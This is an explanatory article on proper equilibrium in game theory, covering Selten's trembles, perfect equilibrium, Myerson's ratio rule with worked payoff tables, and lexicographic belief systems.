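# Proper equilibrium: full-support trembles and epsilon-proper best responses

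## What is a tremble, and why was Nash equilibrium thought to need one?

Proper equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. The American economist Roger Myerson introduced it in 1978 as a stricter version of Nash equilibrium, the field's standard notion of a stable outcome. A proper equilibrium has to remain sensible when every player may occasionally make a mistake, with mistakes that hurt the player more being far rarer than those that hurt less. The German economist Reinhard Selten had introduced the idea of occasional mistakes, or trembles, a few years earlier to rule out Nash equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

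### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players. Each player i has a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. Game theorists call this description the normal form. With two players it fits in a table, where one player picks the row and the other the column, simultaneously and independently.

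Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and a profile σ lists one mixed strategy for each player. Player i's expected payoff is the average over all combinations a = (a₁, a₂, …), weighted by how likely each one is:

uᵢ(σ) = Σₐ σ₁(a₁) · σ₂(a₂) · … · uᵢ(a)

Let σ₋ᵢ be the strategies of everyone except player i. A best response to σ₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected payoff against it. Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is one. In a Nash equilibrium, all players play best responses to each other, so player i plays any pure strategy that is not a best response to σ₋ᵢ with probability zero. Selten's refinement replaces this zero with a small positive probability.

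John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have one only if they do. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. For any pair of pure strategies, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

The usual argument for Nash equilibrium, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets it out, is that a theory of rational play should not defeat itself. Suppose a theory recommends one strategy to each player, everyone knows the theory, and no court or contract can enforce it. If the recommendation is not a Nash equilibrium, somebody gains by ignoring it. So a good recommendation has to be a Nash equilibrium. The argument gives no assurance in the other direction, that every Nash equilibrium is a good recommendation,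 and a very small game is enough to show that some are not:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player's payoff is listed first. (Up, Left) is an equilibrium. So is (Down, Right), because a player who deviates alone still gets 0. There are no others, because Up is the only best response if Left has any positive probability, and Left is the only best response if Up has any positive probability.

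Yet it is hard to see why anyone would settle on (Down, Right). Up never does worse than Down, and does better if the column player chooses Left. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and strictly better against something. Up weakly dominates Down, and Left weakly dominates Right. The bad equilibrium holds only because each player is certain of the other's choice. If the column player chooses Left with probability δ > 0, Up earns δ and Down earns 0, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a slip is reason enough to switch to Up.

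### Game trees and empty threats

The defect in the 2×2 game also appears in ordinary situations where people move in sequence. A game tree, or extensive form, lists the moves in order, with a payoff for each player at every end point. It also groups the points at which a player moves into information sets. Two points are in the same information set if the player moving there cannot tell which of them the game has reached.

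A pure strategy in a game tree is a "complete contingent plan" (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 2*). It specifies a move at each of the player's information sets, including those that the rest of the plan makes unreachable. A player with ten information sets and two moves at each therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies. Once every player has chosen a plan, the outcome is fixed apart from chance, so any tree can be turned into a table with complete plans as its rows and columns.

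The lecture notes of Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, contain a standard example. An entrant decides whether to enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent firm either fights, which leaves both with 0, or yields, which gives each of them 2. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 3 and the entrant 1. In the table the incumbent chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Enter | Stay out |
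|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

(Yield, Enter) and (Fight, Stay out) are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the threat of a fight keeps the entrant out, so making the threat doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 2 from yielding, so it would yield. An entrant who realizes this would enter. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out the threat because it requires only that each plan be a best response to what the others are expected to do, and a move at a point that play never reaches doesn't affect anyone's expected payoff. In the table, the defect is again that Yield weakly dominates Fight.

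In 1965, Selten proposed a first remedy: the strategies must also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the tree that is a complete game in its own right. This rules out the threat above, but it fails after a trivial change of a kind that van Damme describes in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (1991). Suppose the entrant has two ways of entering, with identical payoffs, and the incumbent sees that entry has happened but not which way. The incumbent's information set now contains two points, and no subgame starts at either of them, so the requirement no longer rules out the empty threat.

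Selten returned to the question in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1974; journal version 1975). In the abstract, he concedes that his earlier use of "perfect" was premature, renames the old concept "subgame perfect", and uses "perfect" for a new concept.

### Trembles and perfect equilibrium

The new idea was to do away with unreached points altogether. Selten supposed that at each information set a player suffers, with some small probability, from what he called "momentary insanity". The player then makes some move or other, for reasons the theory does not go into, and every available move has a positive chance. If the player intends to choose move c with probability s(c), the actual probability is

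(1 − ε) · s(c) + ε · q(c)

where ε is the chance of a lapse at that information set and q(c) > 0 is the chance that a lapse produces c. Lapses at different information sets are independent. A tremble, in this sense, is a small probability on something the player does not intend to do. With trembles everywhere, play reaches every part of the tree now and then, so a foolish plan for any part of it has a cost. In the entry game, if the entrant comes in by mistake with probability δ, yielding earns the incumbent 2δ more than fighting. That holds however small δ is, and it holds in the version with two indistinguishable ways of entering.

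Van Damme treats the perturbed game as a device for evaluating counterfactuals, so trembles need not imply that people are clumsy. To know whether staying out is wise, the entrant must ask what would happen if it came in. By hypothesis a rational entrant does not come in, but the question can be answered in a slightly altered game where entry does happen. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) instead treat trembles as part of the players' beliefs. Each player has a main theory of how the others will play and backup theories that break any ties the main theory leaves.

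Weibull credits the following definition, for games in table form, to Myerson. A strategy has full support if it gives every pure strategy a positive probability. A profile is **ε-perfect** if every player's strategy has full support and every pure strategy that is not a best response to the others has probability at most ε. A **perfect equilibrium** is a limit of ε-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero. Nash equilibrium requires pure strategies that are not best responses to have probability zero, while ε-perfect profiles give them small positive probabilities that reach zero only in the limit.

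An equivalent definition, often easier to use, is that σ is perfect if some sequence of full-support profiles converges to σ and each σᵢ is a best response to the others' strategies at every step. To prove the equivalence, we start from ε-perfect profiles that converge to σ. Once ε is small, any pure strategy that σᵢ uses has probability above ε, so it must be a best response to the perturbed play. Conversely, if σᵢ is a best response throughout the sequence, it gives zero probability to any pure strategy that is not a best response. The probability of each such strategy therefore shrinks to zero along the sequence, and the largest of these probabilities can serve as ε.

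In the 2×2 game, Up is the row player's only best response when the column player gives both columns positive probability. Down therefore has probability at most ε in every ε-perfect profile and zero in the limit, so (Down, Right) is not perfect. (Up, Left) is perfect because the profile in which each player deviates from it with probability ε is ε-perfect for every ε below one half.

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. If each player must play each pure strategy with some minimum probability, the constrained game still has a Nash equilibrium by the usual fixed-point argument. As the minimum shrinks to zero, some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a perfect equilibrium. Wolitzky points out that two kinds of Nash equilibrium are always perfect. If each player has a unique best response, a small enough disturbance cannot overturn a strict preference. If the equilibrium has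 full support, the constant sequence at that equilibrium satisfies the definition. Perfection can therefore rule out only equilibria in which a player is indifferent between strategies while some opponent leaves a strategy unused, which are common in sequential games.

### One sequence is enough

The definition requires *some* sequence of trembles that supports the equilibrium. It would be natural to ask for more, namely that the equilibrium hold up against every sequence of small trembles. Wolitzky gives a game in which nothing meets that standard:

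| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Up is better for the row player than Middle or Down whatever the column player does, so the row player chooses Up in every equilibrium. The column player then gets 2 from either Left or Right, so only the row player's possible mistakes can break the tie. Left is the only best response if Middle is the more likely mistake, and Right is if Down is more likely. Mixing Left and Right is a best response only if the two mistakes are equally likely. Each of these equilibria is therefore perfect, because some choice of trembles supports it, but none is robust to all trembles. Requiring such robustness would leave some games with no solution, which is a serious drawback in a theory meant to advise players in every game.

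### Perfection and weak dominance

A weakly dominated strategy is never a best response to full-support play, so no perfect equilibrium of a normal-form game uses one. With two players the converse also holds, so the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. Blume and colleagues use this known characterisation.

The proof builds the trembles from one full-support strategy for each player. If player 1's strategy is not weakly dominated, a separating-hyperplane argument shows that it is a best response to some full-support strategy τ of player 2. In a Nash equilibrium, it is also a best response to player 2's strategy σ₂. Expected payoffs are linear in player 2's probabilities, so it is a best response to the mixture (1 − ε)σ₂ + ετ too. This mixture has full support and tends to σ₂ as ε tends to 0. The same construction works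 for player 2, and together the two constructions give the sequence that the definition requires.

With three players, the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose players 2 and 3 each have a strategy that is strictly best whatever the others do, so any other choice is a slip. Player 1 chooses between a safe option, which pays 1 unless *both* of the others slip, and a risky one, which pays 1 if neither slips or both do. Each option pays 0 otherwise. The risky option is not weakly dominated, because it does better when both slip. But if the others slip independently with small probabilities δ and η, the safe option's expected payoff is higher by δ + η − 3δη, which is positive. So the Nash equilibrium in which player 1 takes the risky option and the others don't slip is undominated but not perfect. Player 1 could justify the risky option only by believing that slips tend to occur together, which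 independent trembles rule out.

### Which mistakes are likelier?

The column player in Wolitzky's game needed an opinion about which slip was more probable, and the definition of perfect equilibrium accepts any opinion whatever. This has an awkward consequence, which Weibull illustrates by giving the entrant a third and foolish option, here called Blunder:

| | Enter | Stay out | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
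| **Fight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

Adding the Blunder column makes the empty threat part of a perfect equilibrium, even though the entrant always loses by blundering and always gets 1 by staying out. Fight now does better than Yield against Blunder, so it is no longer weakly dominated. Suppose the incumbent yields with probability ε, and the entrant blunders with probability ε and enters with probability ε/3. Fighting then beats yielding by ε/3, and staying out is the entrant's best response for small ε, so the profile is ε-perfect. It converges to (Fight, Stay out) as ε goes to 0.

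Fight is the better reply only if the entrant is more than twice as likely to blunder as to enter. Against an incumbent who almost certainly fights, entering lowers the entrant's payoff by about 1 compared with staying out, and blundering lowers it by about 3. The trembles that support the threat therefore have the entrant making the worse mistake three times as often as the lesser one. Van Damme objects that a strictly dominated strategy should not affect whether an outcome is self-enforcing, and reports Myerson's diagnosis that a player will try harder to avoid the worse mistake. Selten's definition does not reflect this difference, because it leaves the cause of mistakes unspecified and bounds the probability of each by the same ε. Requiring robustness to all trembles would not solve the problem, because some games would then have no solution. The definition needs a rule about which trembles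 count, and Myerson's rule, which underlies proper equilibrium, ties the probability of a mistake to how much it lowers the player's payoff.

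## What is a proper equilibrium?

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, kept Selten's trembles but restricted which of them may support an equilibrium. If one strategy gives a player a lower payoff than another, its probability must be a tiny fraction of the other's. In the entry game with Blunder, blundering always gives the entrant a lower payoff than entering, so the incumbent must treat a blunder as a much rarer mistake than entering, and yielding becomes the better reply.

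In a paper he wrote as a student in 1974, Myerson used "proper equilibrium" for an idea he had arrived at independently and that was close to Selten's perfect equilibrium. He later gave the name to the stricter concept. He published the student paper in 1996 as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium*.

### The definition

Let ε be a number between 0 and 1. A profile σ is an **ε-proper equilibrium** if every player's strategy has full support and, for any two pure strategies s and s′ of the same player i,

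if uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ), then σᵢ(s) ≤ ε · σᵢ(s′).

A **proper equilibrium** is the limit of a sequence of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. A player's strategy σᵢ is an ε-proper best response to the others' strategies if it has full support and satisfies the inequality for those strategies. An ε-proper equilibrium is then a profile in which every player plays an ε-proper best response to the others.

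Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that a player's four pure strategies have payoffs of 5, 3, 3 and −20 against the others' strategies. If the best strategy has a weight of 1, the two middle strategies can have any positive weights up to 0.01, say 0.01 and 0.004. The worst strategy can have at most a hundredth of the weight of each of the other three, so its weight is at most 0.00004, a hundredth of 0.004. Dividing all four weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

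The limits compound, so a strategy with two different payoff levels above it has at most ε² times the probability of the best strategy, one with three has at most ε³, and so on. The limits depend only on the order of the payoffs, so if the worst strategy paid 2.99 instead of −20, its probability would still have to stay below 0.00004.

As ε shrinks, the probabilities of inferior strategies go to zero, as they do in ε-perfect profiles, so the limit does not show which mistakes were rarer. The ranking of mistakes still matters because it affects what the other players prefer along the sequence, and therefore which profiles can be limits. For the same reason, the condition uses payoffs against the fully mixed σ₋ᵢ rather than against the limit. Two strategies may tie against the limit but differ slightly all along the sequence, and even a slight difference makes the worse one far rarer.

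As with perfect equilibrium, one supporting sequence is sufficient.

### Why ties are left free

The condition puts no limit on the relative probabilities of two strategies with equal payoffs. Requiring equal probabilities for them would leave some games without a solution. An example is a version of matching pennies in which the matcher earns 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The opponent earns 1 when the sides differ, and all other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, the matcher shows each side half the time and the opponent shows heads one third of the time. The opponent is indifferent between the two sides but must show them with unequal probabilities, because the matcher would otherwise strictly prefer heads.

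This equilibrium is proper because the definition does not restrict the relative probabilities of strategies with equal payoffs. Every pure strategy is a best response, so the inequality never applies, and the constant sequence at the equilibrium satisfies the definition. The same is true of any full-support Nash equilibrium of any game.

### Myerson's example

To show that his concept is stricter than Selten's, Myerson used a game with three strategies for each player. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces it. The two players always get the same payoff as each other, so one number per cell is enough:

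| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **B** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The top left corner of Myerson's game is the 2×2 game of the previous section, with (M, C) in place of the implausible equilibrium (Down, Right). Myerson's game adds one bad strategy for each player. It is symmetric, so whatever holds for the row player also holds for the column player, with L, C and R corresponding to T, M and B.

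Let l, c and r be the probabilities of L, C and R. The row player's expected payoffs are:

- T: l − 9r
- M: −7r
- B: −9l − 7c − 7r

So T's expected payoff exceeds M's by l − 2r, and M's exceeds B's by 9l + 7c.

The game has exactly three Nash equilibria, all in pure strategies. Each player gets 1 at (T, L), 0 at (M, C) and −7 at (B, R). M gives the row player a higher payoff than B unless the column player is certain to choose R, so the row player uses B in equilibrium only in that case. By symmetry, the column player uses R only if the row player is certain to choose B. So (B, R) is the only equilibrium in which B or R is used, and r is zero in any other. If l is positive, T is then the row player's only best response, and L is the only best response to T, which gives (T, L). If l is zero, the column player is certain to choose C, which is a best response only if the row player never chooses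 T. This gives (M, C).

Perfection eliminates (B, R). M gives a payoff 9 higher than B against L, 7 higher against C and the same against R, so M weakly dominates B, and no perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy.

(M, C) is perfect, however. Suppose the column player intends C but plays L and R by mistake with probability ε each. T then gives the row player ε − 9ε = −8ε, M gives −7ε, and B gives −7 − 2ε, so M is the unique best response. If the row player makes the corresponding mistakes, C is the column player's unique best response. The resulting profile is therefore ε-perfect for every ε below one half, and it converges to (M, C) as ε goes to 0. In the 2×2 game, any chance of Left was enough reason to abandon Down. Here a chance of L also favors T over M, but R is just as likely as L, and T does worse than M by 2 against R and better by only 1 against L.

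With ε at 0.01, the column player's payoff is −0.08 from L, −0.07 from C and −7.02 from R. Choosing L by mistake therefore lowers the payoff by 0.01, and choosing R by mistake lowers it by 6.95, nearly 700 times as much, yet the supporting profile makes the two mistakes equally likely.

Myerson's condition excludes (M, C) because no sequence of ε-proper equilibria converges to it. Near (M, C) the row player almost always chooses M, so L gives the column player a payoff of about 0 and R gives about −7. An ε-proper equilibrium must therefore have r ≤ εl, where l and r are the probabilities of L and R. T's expected payoff then exceeds M's by l − 2r, which is at least (1 − 2ε)l and so is positive for ε below one half. The row player must therefore choose M with at most ε times the probability of T, so M cannot have a probability near one.

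That leaves (T, L). Suppose both players give their three strategies probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε², in the order T, M, B and L, C, R. With ε at 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.990001, 0.009900 and 0.000099, and the row player's payoffs are about 0.989 for T, −0.0007 for M and −8.98 for B. Strategies with higher payoffs have higher probabilities, and each strategy is exactly one hundredth as likely as the one before it, so the profile is ε-proper. For general ε, T has a higher payoff than M as long as 2ε² is below 1, and M always has a higher payoff than B. The same construction therefore gives an ε-proper profile for every smaller ε, and these profiles converge to (T, L) as ε goes to 0.

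The row player's payoffs against three ways of trembling, all with ε at 0.01, show how much depends on the frequency of R:

| Ratio of L to C to R | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 98 : 1 (intends C, equal mistakes) | −0.08 | −0.07 | −7.02 |
| 100 : 10,000 : 1 (intends C, R much rarer than L) | 0.0090 | −0.0007 | −7.02 |
| 10,000 : 100 : 1 (intends L) | 0.9891 | −0.0007 | −8.98 |

Van Damme notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten based their concept of uniformly perfect equilibrium on the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely, whereas proper equilibrium assumes that worse mistakes are less likely. The equal mistakes in the top line of the table support (M, C), so in this game the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about that equilibrium.

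Adding B and R makes (M, C) perfect, much as adding Blunder made the empty-threat equilibrium perfect in the entry game. Van Damme lists this sensitivity to added bad strategies among the deficiencies Myerson wanted to remove.

### Why the rule covers every pair of strategies

A milder rule would require only that each inferior strategy have at most ε times the probability of each best response. (M, C) would pass this rule. At the profile with equal mistakes, M is the only best response, and T and B can each have a small fraction of its probability, in any proportion to each other. (M, C) is not proper because of the comparison between L and R, neither of which the column player intends to use.

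Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games and Proper*, discusses a smaller game of van Damme's in which the point is easier to see. With the strategies renamed, it is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

(Out, Right) is a Nash equilibrium. When the row player chooses Out, the column player gets 2 from either column, so only the row player's mistakes can affect the column player's choice. Left is better by 1 if the row player chooses High by mistake, and Right is better by 1 if the row player chooses Low. Right is therefore a best response only if Low is at least as likely as High. The milder rule would allow Low to be a hundred times as likely as High, because both are worse than Out for the row player. But against Right, High gives the row player 1 and Low gives 0, so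 Myerson's rule requires Low to be much less likely than High. The column player then strictly prefers Left, and (Out, Right) is not proper. When the column player chooses Left, the proper equilibrium is (High, Left), in which the row player gets 4.

In a larger game the ranking of one player's mistakes can determine the ranking of the other's, and the effect can then come back to the first player. Hillas constructs a case:

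| | V | Z | Y | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

(A, V) is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, so it is perfect. To see whether it is proper, suppose the row player nearly always chooses A and the column player nearly always chooses V.

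Against A, the column player gets 1 from W or X and 0 from Y, so Y must be far less likely than either W or X. The row player's three inferior strategies are B, C and D. B and C differ only against W, where B gives the row player 1 more, and against Y, where it gives 1 less. Since W is more likely than Y, B has a higher expected payoff than C. In the same way, B and D differ only against X and Y, and since X is more likely than Y, B has a higher expected payoff than D. So C and D must both be far less likely than B.

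V and Z are equally good for the column player against A, so the choice between them depends on the probabilities of B, C and D. Z's payoff is 1 higher than V's against B and 1 lower against C or D. Since B is by far the most likely of the three, Z is strictly better than V, so V can have at most ε times the probability of Z. This contradicts the assumption that the column player nearly always chooses V, so (A, V) is not proper. The result depends on the ranking of B, C and D, even though the row player intends to play none of them. A rule that only separated best responses from other strategies would not rank them, and so would not rule out (A, V).

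### Perfect, proper and strict equilibria

Every proper equilibrium is perfect. If s is not a best response in an ε-proper equilibrium, some other strategy s′ has a higher expected payoff, so the probability of s is at most ε times the probability of s′, and therefore at most ε. An ε-proper equilibrium is thus ε-perfect, so a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero is a perfect equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium because expected payoffs are continuous in the probabilities. If a strategy is worse than another against the limit, it is also worse against profiles close to the limit, so its probability in the nearby ε-perfect equilibria is at most ε, and its probability in the limit is zero.

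Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every perfect equilibrium is Nash, but the converses are false. In Myerson's 3×3 game, (B, R) is Nash but not perfect, and (M, C) is perfect but not proper. Myerson also proved that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium.

A strict equilibrium is one in which each player's strategy is the unique best response to the others' strategies. Every strict equilibrium is proper, but proving this takes a little more care than proving that every strict equilibrium is perfect. Under small trembles, the equilibrium strategies remain the unique best responses, but the ranking of the inferior strategies can change. One player's ranking may depend on the probabilities of another's inferior strategies, as in Hillas's game, so it is not enough to assign probabilities 1, ε, ε² in some fixed order.

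Every strict equilibrium is proper, and this follows from the existence of ε-proper equilibria. Let a* be a strict equilibrium of a game G, and let G′ be the same game with a large bonus added to each player i's payoff whenever i plays aᵢ*. If the bonus is large enough, aᵢ* is player i's best choice in G′ whatever the others do. G′ has an ε-proper equilibrium for each ε, and in it every strategy other than aᵢ* has probability at most ε, so these profiles converge to a* as ε goes to zero. The bonus doesn't affect the payoffs of the other strategies, so their order is the same in G as in G′. Once ε is small, aᵢ* is also the best strategy in G, because a* is strict and the profile is close to it. The same profiles are therefore ε-proper in G, and a* is proper.

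If every equilibrium of a game is strict, properness eliminates none of them. In Myerson's game (T, L) is strict, and so is (High, Left) in van Damme's. The equilibria that fail leave some player indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and another one, and the mistakes that properness allows break the tie in favor of the other.

### How much the ranking assumes

The usual reason for assuming that worse mistakes are less likely, which van Damme attributes to Myerson, is that people try harder to avoid them. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that this does not follow from the underlying thought experiment. There, mistakes simply happen to passive players, and nothing explains why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones. The article proposes a refinement in which the players have a more active role.

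The objection has some force. Greater effort might well make a worse mistake rarer, but Myerson's condition requires more. The ratio of the lesser mistake's probability to the worse one's must grow without limit as ε goes to zero, even when their payoffs differ only slightly. The examples above need much less than this. In Myerson's game, (M, C) fails as soon as R is less than half as likely as L. In van Damme's, (Out, Right) fails as soon as Low is less likely than High, and the argument against (A, V) in Hillas's game works for any ε below one half. Someone who doubts that a worse mistake is infinitely rarer than a lesser one can still accept all three results if they think it is less than half as likely.

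The condition may also be too weak, because it restricts the relative probabilities of one player's mistakes but not those of mistakes by different players. Suppose player 1 can insure against a slip by player 2 or a slip by player 3, but not both, and the insurance pays 1 if the insured player slips and 0 otherwise. Slipping always lowers player 2's payoff. Player 3 gets the same payoff either way and intends not to slip. Since player 3's two strategies tie, Myerson's condition allows player 3 to slip with an arbitrarily small probability, for instance ε², while player 2 slips with a probability of about ε. Insuring against player 2 is then the better choice, and the equilibrium in which player 1 does so is proper, although it seems more natural to insure against player 3, who has no reason to be careful.

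*Extended Proper Equilibrium*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, adds restrictions across players to deal with such cases. Everyone must treat a mistake that doesn't lower a player's equilibrium payoff as more likely than any mistake that does, even when different players make them, so player 1 has to guard against player 3's mistakes. Every finite game has an extended proper equilibrium. With two players, the concept is equivalent to Myerson's because each player has only one opponent whose mistakes need ranking.

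## Why must every strategy have positive probability?

Myerson's definition combines full support with a ratio rule, under which a worse strategy must have at most ε times the probability of a better one. Myerson added the ratio rule to Selten's concept, but the rule has no effect without full support.

### Removing one condition at a time

Without full support, the ratio rule alone would select exactly the Nash equilibria. Let σ be any Nash equilibrium. If s gives player i a lower payoff than s′ against σ₋ᵢ, then s is not a best response, so σᵢ(s) = 0. The rule requires σᵢ(s) ≤ ε · σᵢ(s′), which holds because the left side is zero. So σ satisfies the rule for every ε, and it is the limit of the constant sequence at σ. Conversely, every limit of profiles that satisfy the rule as ε → 0 is a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason that every perfect equilibrium is one.

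In Myerson's 3×3 game, allowing zero probabilities brings back both equilibria that properness eliminates. At (M, C) the column player prefers L to R, so R may have at most ε times the probability of L. Both have probability zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 and holds. The equilibrium (B, R) also satisfies the rule, even though it uses weakly dominated strategies.

(M, C) survives only if neither player ever makes a mistake. If the column player sometimes chooses L by mistake, the ratio rule makes R far less likely than L, and the row player has to abandon M, as in the proof that (M, C) is not proper. So L must have probability zero, and the rule then forces R to have probability zero too. The ratio rule alone allows this, so full support is needed to rule out (M, C) by requiring every mistake to have positive probability.

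If we keep full support but require only that each strategy that is not a best response have probability at most ε, the limits as ε goes to 0 are the perfect equilibria. In Myerson's game, these are (T, L) and (M, C). We still need some condition on payoffs, because every profile is a limit of full-support profiles.

| | Zero probabilities allowed | Full support required |
|---|---|---|
| **Each inferior strategy has probability at most ε** | Nash: (T, L), (M, C), (B, R) | Perfect: (T, L), (M, C) |
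| **Each worse strategy has at most ε times the probability of any better one** | Nash: (T, L), (M, C), (B, R) | Proper: (T, L) |

With zeros allowed, replacing the weaker rule with the stronger one changes nothing. With full support, it eliminates (M, C).

### Beliefs in order of priority

Full support conflicts with certainty about what the opponent will play. At (M, C) the row player should be certain that the column player will choose C, but should also have a view on whether L or R is the more likely deviation. A single probability distribution cannot represent both. Giving L and R probability zero leaves them unranked, and giving them positive probability means the row player is no longer certain of C. Myerson's definition avoids this problem by taking a limit. Blume and colleagues instead give each player a ranked list of beliefs.

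A **lexicographic probability system** is a finite list p = (p₁, p₂, …, p_K) of probability distributions over what the opponents might do. The player compares two strategies by their expected payoffs under p₁. If those are equal, the player compares them under p₂, then under p₃, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter in which they differ. A difference under one distribution outweighs any difference under later ones, however large.

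Ordinary expected utility theory rules out such preferences through its Archimedean axiom, which implies, roughly, that a large enough prize can compensate for a small enough chance of getting it. Blume and colleagues use a weaker version of the axiom from their companion paper. The lists are also close to probabilities that can be infinitely small. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) describes how to turn a list into a single distribution by giving the second belief a weight of ε, the third a weight of ε², and so on, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

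*Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* describes the first distribution as the player's primary hypothesis and the second as an alternative that the player considers infinitely less plausible but is willing to entertain. The same outcome can have positive probability under both. For example, someone may be confident that a coin is fair and have a secondary hypothesis that it favors heads, and heads is possible under either hypothesis.

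Three further definitions carry Myerson's conditions over to lists:

- A list has **full support** if every strategy of the opponents has positive probability at some level.
- One strategy is **infinitely more likely** than another if it first has positive probability at an earlier level.
- The players' lists **respect preferences** if, whenever a player strictly prefers one of their own strategies to another, the opponents' lists make the preferred strategy infinitely more likely.

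Respecting preferences is the counterpart of the ratio rule. Each player's preferences here are the lexicographic ones that follow from that player's own list, so the row player's beliefs about L and R must be consistent with the column player's beliefs about T, M and B.

In a **lexicographic Nash equilibrium**, each player's first-level belief coincides with the strategies that the others actually use, and any strategy with positive probability in that belief is lexicographically optimal for the player who would use it. The definition says nothing about later levels. Blume and colleagues prove three results for two-player games, which match the three concepts in the table above:

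- A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when some lists make it a lexicographic Nash equilibrium.
- It is a perfect equilibrium exactly when some lists with full support do so.
- It is a proper equilibrium exactly when some lists with full support that respect preferences do so.

The first result is nearly immediate because a list with one level is enough. For the second result, a two-level list is enough, with the opponent's equilibrium strategy at the first level and the full-support strategy τ from the earlier proof about weak dominance at the second.

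### From trembles to lists and back

The third result rests on a translation between lists and sequences of trembles. To turn a list with three levels into a tremble, choose small weights r₁ and r₂ and form the mixture

(1 − r₁)p₁ + r₁[(1 − r₂)p₂ + r₂p₃].

Longer lists are nested in the same way. Blume and colleagues show that, for any finite set of strategies, there is a sequence of weights shrinking to zero such that, against every resulting mixture, one strategy has a higher expected payoff than another exactly when the list ranks it higher. The weights need only be small enough that later levels never reverse a strict difference at an earlier one.

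In the other direction, every sequence of probability distributions over a finite set has a subsequence that comes from a single list in this way. The first level p₁ is the limit of a convergent subsequence. The proof then subtracts from each distribution in that subsequence the largest multiple of p₁ that leaves no negative probabilities, and rescales the remainder to sum to one. The limit of these remainders, again along a subsequence, is p₂, and repeating the steps on the remainders gives the later levels. Each round removes at least one possibility, so the list is finite.

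Suppose the column player chooses C with probability 1 − ε − ε², L with probability ε and R with probability ε². As ε goes to 0, this strategy converges to C. Conditional on not choosing C, the player chooses L with probability 1/(1 + ε) and R with probability ε/(1 + ε), which converges to L. Once L is also removed, only R is left. The list is therefore C, then L, then R, with weights r₁ = ε + ε² and r₂ = ε/(1 + ε). If L and R both have probability ε instead, the list has only two levels, C and then an even mixture of L and R.

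The translation also explains why a list that respects preferences produces ε-proper play. A player's strategies can be grouped by the level at which each first appears in the opponent's list. Because the list respects preferences, the player is indifferent among the strategies in a group and likes them at least as much as those in any later group. In the mixture, a strategy from a later group has at most about r/m times the probability of one from an earlier group, where r is the weight separating the two levels and m is the smallest positive probability in the earlier level. Since r/m goes to zero with r, it can serve as the ε in Myerson's rule.

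Levels sometimes have to overlap for this to work. Blume and colleagues give a game with two rows and three columns, in whose only equilibrium the row player plays each row half the time and the column player plays each of the first two columns half the time. If the row player's second-level belief consisted of the unused third column alone, the row player would strictly prefer one of the rows, and the equilibrium would fail. The second level must also include one of the columns from the first level, in the proportion that keeps the row player indifferent.

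### Myerson's example in terms of beliefs

Lists make it easy to see which condition (M, C) violates. The table shows the row player's expected payoffs in Myerson's game at each level of four lists that all begin with certainty about C.

| Row player's list | T | M | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | −7 | T or M |
| C, then L and R equally | 0, −4 | 0, −3.5 | −7, −8 | M |
| C, then R, then L | 0, −9, 1 | 0, −7, 0 | −7, −7, −9 | M |
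| C, then L, then R | 0, 1, −9 | 0, 0, −7 | −7, −9, −7 | T |

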